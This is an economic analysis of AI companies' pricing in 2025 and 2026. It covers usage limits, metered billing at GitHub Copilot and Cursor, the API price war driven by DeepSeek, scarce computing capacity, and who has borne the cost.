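Governments could make companies share their data, which would spread the lessons but weaken the incentive to pay for them. Hagiu and Wright warn that such rules may hurt customers. Suppose three companies like the one in the earlier table must pool their conversations, so each stops subsidising at 100,000 instead of 1 million. Each can now learn from 300,000 conversations, which makes its service worth about 0.5 less to each customer. The companies together subsidise 2.7 million fewer conversations, which saves them 1.35 million. But across their 3 million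 customers, the loss in value is about 1.6 million, slightly more than the saving.

The result would be different if the service stopped improving after 300,000 conversations. Customers would then lose nothing from sharing, and the companies would no longer pay three times for the same lessons. *Data Sharing and Competition in Learning-by-Deploying Industries* (2026) compares firms that learn only from their own products with firms that pool their experience, and likewise finds that the case for sharing depends heavily on how long extra experience remains useful.

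## Who pays when AI subsidies shrink

Once an AI company has learned what it can from cheap use and won the customers it wanted, it has less reason to keep losing money on them. In March 2026, Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* predicted that AI companies would win users with low prices and then raise prices, as Amazon and Uber had. OpenAI and Anthropic were widely expected to sell shares to the public, and the article argued that the new shareholders would demand profits. May Habib, head of the AI company Writer, told Axios that the companies would raise prices "because they have to".

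The price of a token has since fallen sharply. The average cost per token fell by 57 per cent between April and October, according to figures from Vercel, a company that passes developers' requests on to AI models, cited in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026). Heavy users of flat-rate plans did face tighter terms, which is closer to what Axios predicted, but AI companies withdrew some of the changes that would have cost those users most. Customers also spent more in total even as AI became cheaper, as Axios had expected.

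### Which changes took effect

The table lists the main changes that would have left users paying more or getting less. API prices are for a million tokens read and a million written.

| Due | What changed | Old terms | New terms | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Cursor's $20 plan | 500 requests a month | $20 of use at API prices | Took effect |
| August 2025 | Claude's paid plans | A limit for every five hours | A weekly limit as well | Took effect |
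| February 2026 | Free ChatGPT | No advertisements | Advertisements | Took effect |
| April 2026 | Claude plans used in OpenClaw | Covered by the plan | Paid for separately | Took effect |
| June 2026 | GitHub Copilot | A set number of requests | Credits equal to the plan's price, spent at API prices | Took effect |
| June 2026 | Automated use of Claude plans | Covered by the plan | $20 to $200 of credit, then API prices | Paused |
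| September 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5, API | $2 and $10 | $3 and $15 | Cancelled |
| October 2026 | ChatGPT's $200 plan | Full allowance | Half the allowance | Cancelled |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon, API | $2 and $10 | $4 and $20 | Took effect |

Providers tightened their terms first on coding tools, whose customers had started to run agents for hours at a time. Under Cursor's new terms, one long task could use as much of the plan as dozens of short questions. Some customers ran up unexpected charges, and Cursor apologised and offered refunds but kept the new terms. Anthropic expected its weekly limits to affect fewer than 5 per cent of subscribers.

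Fast Company Middle East's *AI companies are tightening token limits* describes two further changes in April 2026. OpenAI began counting use of its coding tool Codex by token instead of by message. Anthropic stopped subscribers from using their plans to run OpenClaw, a third-party agent, and directed them to the API.

In May, Anthropic tried to go further by announcing separate billing for all automated use, in which a program rather than a person sends the requests. Each subscriber would get a monthly credit for such use and pay full API prices once it ran out, according to The Decoder's *Claude subscriptions get separate budgets for programmatic use*. The change would also have applied to people who run Claude inside another company's software, such as the code editor made by Zed (2026).

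The new billing never took effect. On 15 June, the day it was due to start, Anthropic announced that it had paused the plan, according to its *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026). In October it gave subscribers to its more expensive plans monthly API credits anyway, while automated use continued to count towards their ordinary limits, so these customers ended up with more than they had before the new billing was announced.

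OpenAI both tightened and loosened its usage limits. In late August it restored a five-hour limit on its $20 plan, having removed it earlier in the summer, according to The AI Downside's *‘Brought to You in 5-Hour Increments’* (2026). In September it said it would halve the allowance on its $200 plan without lowering the price. Megalaa and colleagues treated that cut as already made, but McNeal's *OpenAI caves to backlash and reverses course on reducing ChatGPT usage limits* (2026) reports that it wasn't due until 29 October and that OpenAI dropped it that day after customers complained. OpenAI also doubled the allowances on its $100 and $500 plans.

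Usage limits may be tightening again. OpenAI has been testing a single allowance for ordinary chat and longer tasks, and planned to extend it to most paid plans in December (Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Paid Subscribers May Hit Usage Limits Sooner*). Customers who used to chat freely after a long task could then find that the task had used up their allowance for both.

Google is the clearest case of a low launch price that later rose. Faisal (2026), in *Google Doubles Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon Prices as Introductory Rates End*, calculates that a typical coding-agent request, which reads 20,000 tokens and writes 5,000, rose from 9 to 18 cents on 1 December. Some of Google's cheaper Flash models are due to double in price on 1 January 2027, according to Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Pricing*.

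This is weak evidence that Google is exploiting customers who can't leave. Google announced the later price in advance, and developers had been able to buy Carbon for only three weeks, which gave them little time to become tied to it. The new price also matches what Anthropic charges for a competing model, Claude Opus 5.5. The increase looks more like the end of a trial offer for an experience good.

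### A light and a heavy user's bill

The move to metered pricing at GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, affects customers differently. GitHub (2026) explained that under the old terms, a user could pay the same for a quick question as for an agent session lasting several hours. GitHub said it had absorbed much of the difference in cost and could no longer afford to.

Suppose two people subscribe to the $10 plan and each make 100 requests a month, which the old terms allowed. At API prices, one asks short questions that cost 3 cents each, and the other starts agent sessions that cost $1.50 each.

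| | Light user | Heavy user |
|---|---|---|
| Use at API prices | $3 | $150 |
| Bill under the old terms | $10 | $10 |
| Bill under the new terms | $10 | $150 |
| Bill if all use were metered, with no monthly fee | $3 | $150 |
| Bill under the new terms with a model at a fifth of the price | $10 | $30 |

The heavy user's bill rises fifteenfold. The light user saves nothing because GitHub kept the monthly fee and turned it into credit, so they still pay $7 for credit they don't use. Light users may benefit indirectly, since GitHub said the change would let it keep the service reliable and loosen other limits. They also keep the automatic code suggestions, which don't use up credit.

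Few people would pay $150 for something that used to cost $10. The heavy user can cancel, run fewer sessions or switch to a cheaper model, as in the last row. GitHub therefore collects less than the table indicates, although it also saves the cost of the sessions that no longer run.

Companies with many employees can avoid much of the increase because GitHub lets them pool their credits. A firm with ten people on the $19 business plan has $190 of credit a month. If nine of them use $5 each and the tenth uses $140, the total is $185 and the firm pays nothing extra. Light users also offset heavy ones under flat pricing, but then they could work for different firms. For the first three months, GitHub also gave existing business customers more credit, including $30 per person on the $19 plan. People who had paid for a year in advance kept the old system until their plan expired, though requests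 to some models now used up more of their allowance.

### The price war

While the companies tightened these plans, they cut other prices. The first three rows of the table give API prices from Woolf's timeline, and the last two give monthly fees from PYMNTS's *The AI Price War Is Great News for Consumers* (2026).

| Product | Earlier price | Later price |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's small model, Luna | $1 and $6 (June) | $0.10 and $0.50 (September) |
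| OpenAI's larger model, Sol | $5 and $30 (June) | $2 and $10 (September) |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus | $5 and $25 (July) | $4 and $20 (September) |
| Google's entry plan, AI Plus | $7.99 | $4.99 (June) |
| Google's most expensive plan | $250 | $200 (May) |

OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 per cent on 30 July, three weeks after its launch (Axios, *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices*, 2026). In September it cut the price again, by half or slightly more, with the next version. After the July cut, subscribers paid the same for their plans, but a task done with Luna used up less of their allowance.

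A firm can keep an introductory price it had planned to raise, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 5. It launched the model on 30 June at $2 and $10 and said it would charge $3 and $15 from September. On 10 August it made the launch price permanent, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5*.

The saving is smaller than it looks, because Sonnet 5 divides text into smaller pieces, called tokens, than the previous version did. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, notes that the same text comes to about 30 per cent more tokens. Text that used to cost $3 to read therefore costs $2.60 with Sonnet 5, a cut of 13 per cent, although the list price fell by 33 per cent. At the price Anthropic had planned for September, the same text would have cost $3.90, 30 per cent more than with the previous version, at the same list price.

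List prices can also hide a cut. An agent sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step, and the company charges less for this repeated, stored text. In September, Anthropic kept the main prices of Claude Fable, its most expensive model, at $10 and $50 but cut the price of repeated text from $1 to 25 cents. Suppose that out of a million tokens, 970,000 are repeated, 20,000 are new and the model writes 10,000. The bill falls from $1.67 to 94 cents, or by 44 per cent. (Woolf puts the saving at 70 to 75 per cent, which would be right if repeated text made up nearly all of the bill as well as nearly all of the tokens.)

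### Why prices fell

Competition from China is the most visible cause. In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a small model that cost 14 cents to read text and 28 cents to write it. Anyone may also run DeepSeek's models on their own machines. When OpenAI announced Luna in June, it cost seven times as much for reading and 21 times as much for writing. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) describes customers from Silicon Valley to Europe moving to Chinese models as their AI bills rose. Woolf points to a chart that OpenAI published with the July cut, which plots each model's quality against its cost per task. At its old price, Luna would have compared badly with a DeepSeek model.

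OpenAI gave a different reason, lower serving costs. The company says in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) that its Sol model rewrote some of the software that runs it, which helped cut the cost of serving Sol by 20 per cent. Sol's experiments also made it more than 15 per cent more efficient at generating tokens. These savings are far smaller than 80 per cent, and OpenAI gave no figure for Luna.

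Suppose Luna cost 25 cents to serve for every $1 OpenAI charged at launch, in line with what SemiAnalysis seems to assume about list prices. After the cut, OpenAI charges 20 cents for the same work. If the serving cost also fell by a fifth, to 20 cents, OpenAI only breaks even on inference. If Luna had cost 15 cents to serve at launch, it would now cost 12, and OpenAI would still have a margin of 40 per cent. In both cases, most of the price cut comes out of OpenAI's margin. Lower costs may have made the cut affordable, but DeepSeek's prices probably explain its size and timing better.

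Anthropic also attributed the lower price of Claude Opus 5.5 to lower serving costs. That is easier to believe because it cut the main prices by only 20 per cent. OpenAI and Anthropic were clearly also watching each other, since they announced their September cuts to Sol and Opus on the same day.

Customers may also have been unwilling to pay for the best models. In Ramp's billing data for July, Fable had 8 per cent of spending, while the older Opus 4.8 had 28 per cent. Willison (2026) takes this as a sign that Fable's cost made it less popular. But Fable was still fairly new in July, and some companies may not have tried it yet.

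### Scarce computing as a rival explanation

A company that is short of computing capacity would tighten limits even if it had no early losses to recover, so tighter limits don't necessarily mean that recoupment has begun. In the spring of 2026, chips were scarce and data centres were running late. When Anthropic excluded OpenClaw, Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, said the company had to manage its capacity and was giving priority to customers who used its own products and API.

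If a company wants to recover its losses, it will probably raise prices most for the customers who would find it hardest to leave, whether or not they are expensive to serve. If it is short of machines, it will probably restrict the uses that bring in the least money for the computing they need, and relax the limits when new machines arrive.

Most of the restrictions fit the second pattern. They limited agents and automated use but didn't affect people who ask a few questions a day. Some limited use within five-hour periods, which spreads out demand but is an odd way to raise revenue. Before GitHub changed its billing, it stopped letting new business customers sign up online. If a low price had been its only problem, it could have raised the price and kept selling. GitHub described this and other temporary limits as measures to protect reliability.

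The loosening in October fits as well. Around the time OpenAI restored its $200 plan, Anthropic removed the five-hour limit for verified customers on its own $200 plan but kept the weekly one, according to oaoage's *AI ツールの料金・利用上限の変更履歴（2025年から）* (2026), a Japanese log of price changes. Anthropic had spent heavily on extra computing capacity in the months before. That new capacity would explain the timing, but so would rivalry with OpenAI, and the evidence doesn't distinguish between the two.

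The Chinese company Zhipu comes closer to the prediction. It raised its API prices by 83 per cent in early 2026, then announced another increase of 8 per cent. Analysts at JP Morgan attributed the increases to growing demand, which again suggests scarcity. But at about the same time, its competitor Alibaba offered a new model free through OpenRouter, and users used nearly 1.5 trillion tokens in a day.

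Metered billing can stop a company losing money on heavy users without recovering what it has already lost on them. GitHub, like Cursor, sells access to models that other companies make. If it pays those companies close to the API price, the heavy user's $150 bill covers about $150 of costs and recoups none of what GitHub lost on that user before June. A company that runs its own model might spend $37.50 to serve the same use, which would leave $112.50 for past losses and the cost of training. OpenAI or Anthropic can therefore recoup losses through metered billing, provided that price cuts don't erode the margin first.

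### How easily customers leave

Recoupment also depends on switching costs, which seem to be very low for developers. Woolf points out that many coding tools let them switch models by changing a setting, and that recent models are hard to tell apart in use. The AI Downside's *'The Claude Pro Is Consumed Within an Hour'* (2026) collected posts from heavy users who had cancelled Claude or Cursor and moved to Codex or DeepSeek. These posts show that switching is possible, but not how common it is, because people who stay with a product rarely announce it.

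The cancelled changes are better evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI can see how many customers leave after each announcement, and both gave up money by cancelling. Megalaa and colleagues say that OpenAI's generous limits repeatedly forced Anthropic to abandon planned cuts. Uber, by contrast, raised fares in a market where most passengers had only one or two services to choose from.

Cursor and GitHub kept their metered terms even though their customers complained just as loudly. TokenPlans' *The allowance wall* (2026), a review of online discussions among coding-plan subscribers, found that talk of leaving was loudest where a plan gives customers a sum of money to spend at API prices. One customer on Cursor's $200 plan reported that one small task had used 21 per cent of the month's allowance. The two companies probably held firm because they could less easily afford to relent. Anthropic can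 let a subscriber run an agent overnight on a machine that would otherwise sit idle, whereas a reseller may have to pay for every token.

Switching may be harder for large organisations, which have to check a new supplier's security and retrain staff, and for people whose assistant has adapted to their habits. Demirer and colleagues found that most firms on Microsoft's Azure used a single model in a given month, but that doesn't show that they were locked in, because they might still have switched if its price had risen sharply.

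### Who has paid so far

Among individuals, heavy users of coding tools have borne almost all of the cost. Some have paid more and others have had to work with cheaper models. Light users pay the same as before or less, and they can do more with a small model than they could a year ago.

Business customers have paid more than individuals because AI companies moved them to metered prices and didn't reverse the change. DSHR's Blog's *AI's Affordability Crisis* (2026) quotes the head of a small company whose spending rose sevenfold on the first day after Anthropic switched it to token-based pricing in May. SemiAnalysis's figures imply that subscribers had been paying a sixth as much as other customers for the same computing, which would roughly explain the increase. Employers have responded by rationing AI use. Tesla, for example, made staff get approval to spend more than $200 a week.

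Some businesses have avoided the higher prices by using personal plans, which accounted for 28 per cent of company spending on OpenAI's chat products in February, according to Ramp's data in *Don't get used to cheap AI*. These businesses get a discount that OpenAI meant for consumers, which gives OpenAI another reason to limit how much work a personal plan can do.

Advertisers have begun to pay for free use. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) describes advertising as helping to keep ChatGPT free, and by October OpenAI was selling advertisements in 89 countries (OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*). But advertising revenue was running at $1 billion a year in August, only about 2.5 per cent of OpenAI's total revenue at a rate of $10 billion a quarter.

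Investors have paid the most. In 2025, OpenAI had revenue of $13.1 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and DSHR's Blog quotes. Shareholders and lenders covered the $20.9 billion difference, which was more than all of OpenAI's customers paid that year. OpenAI's losses continued through the third quarter of 2026, and each price cut adds to them unless lower costs or extra sales make up for it. So far, shareholders have funded the price war, although they were expected to be the reason prices would rise.
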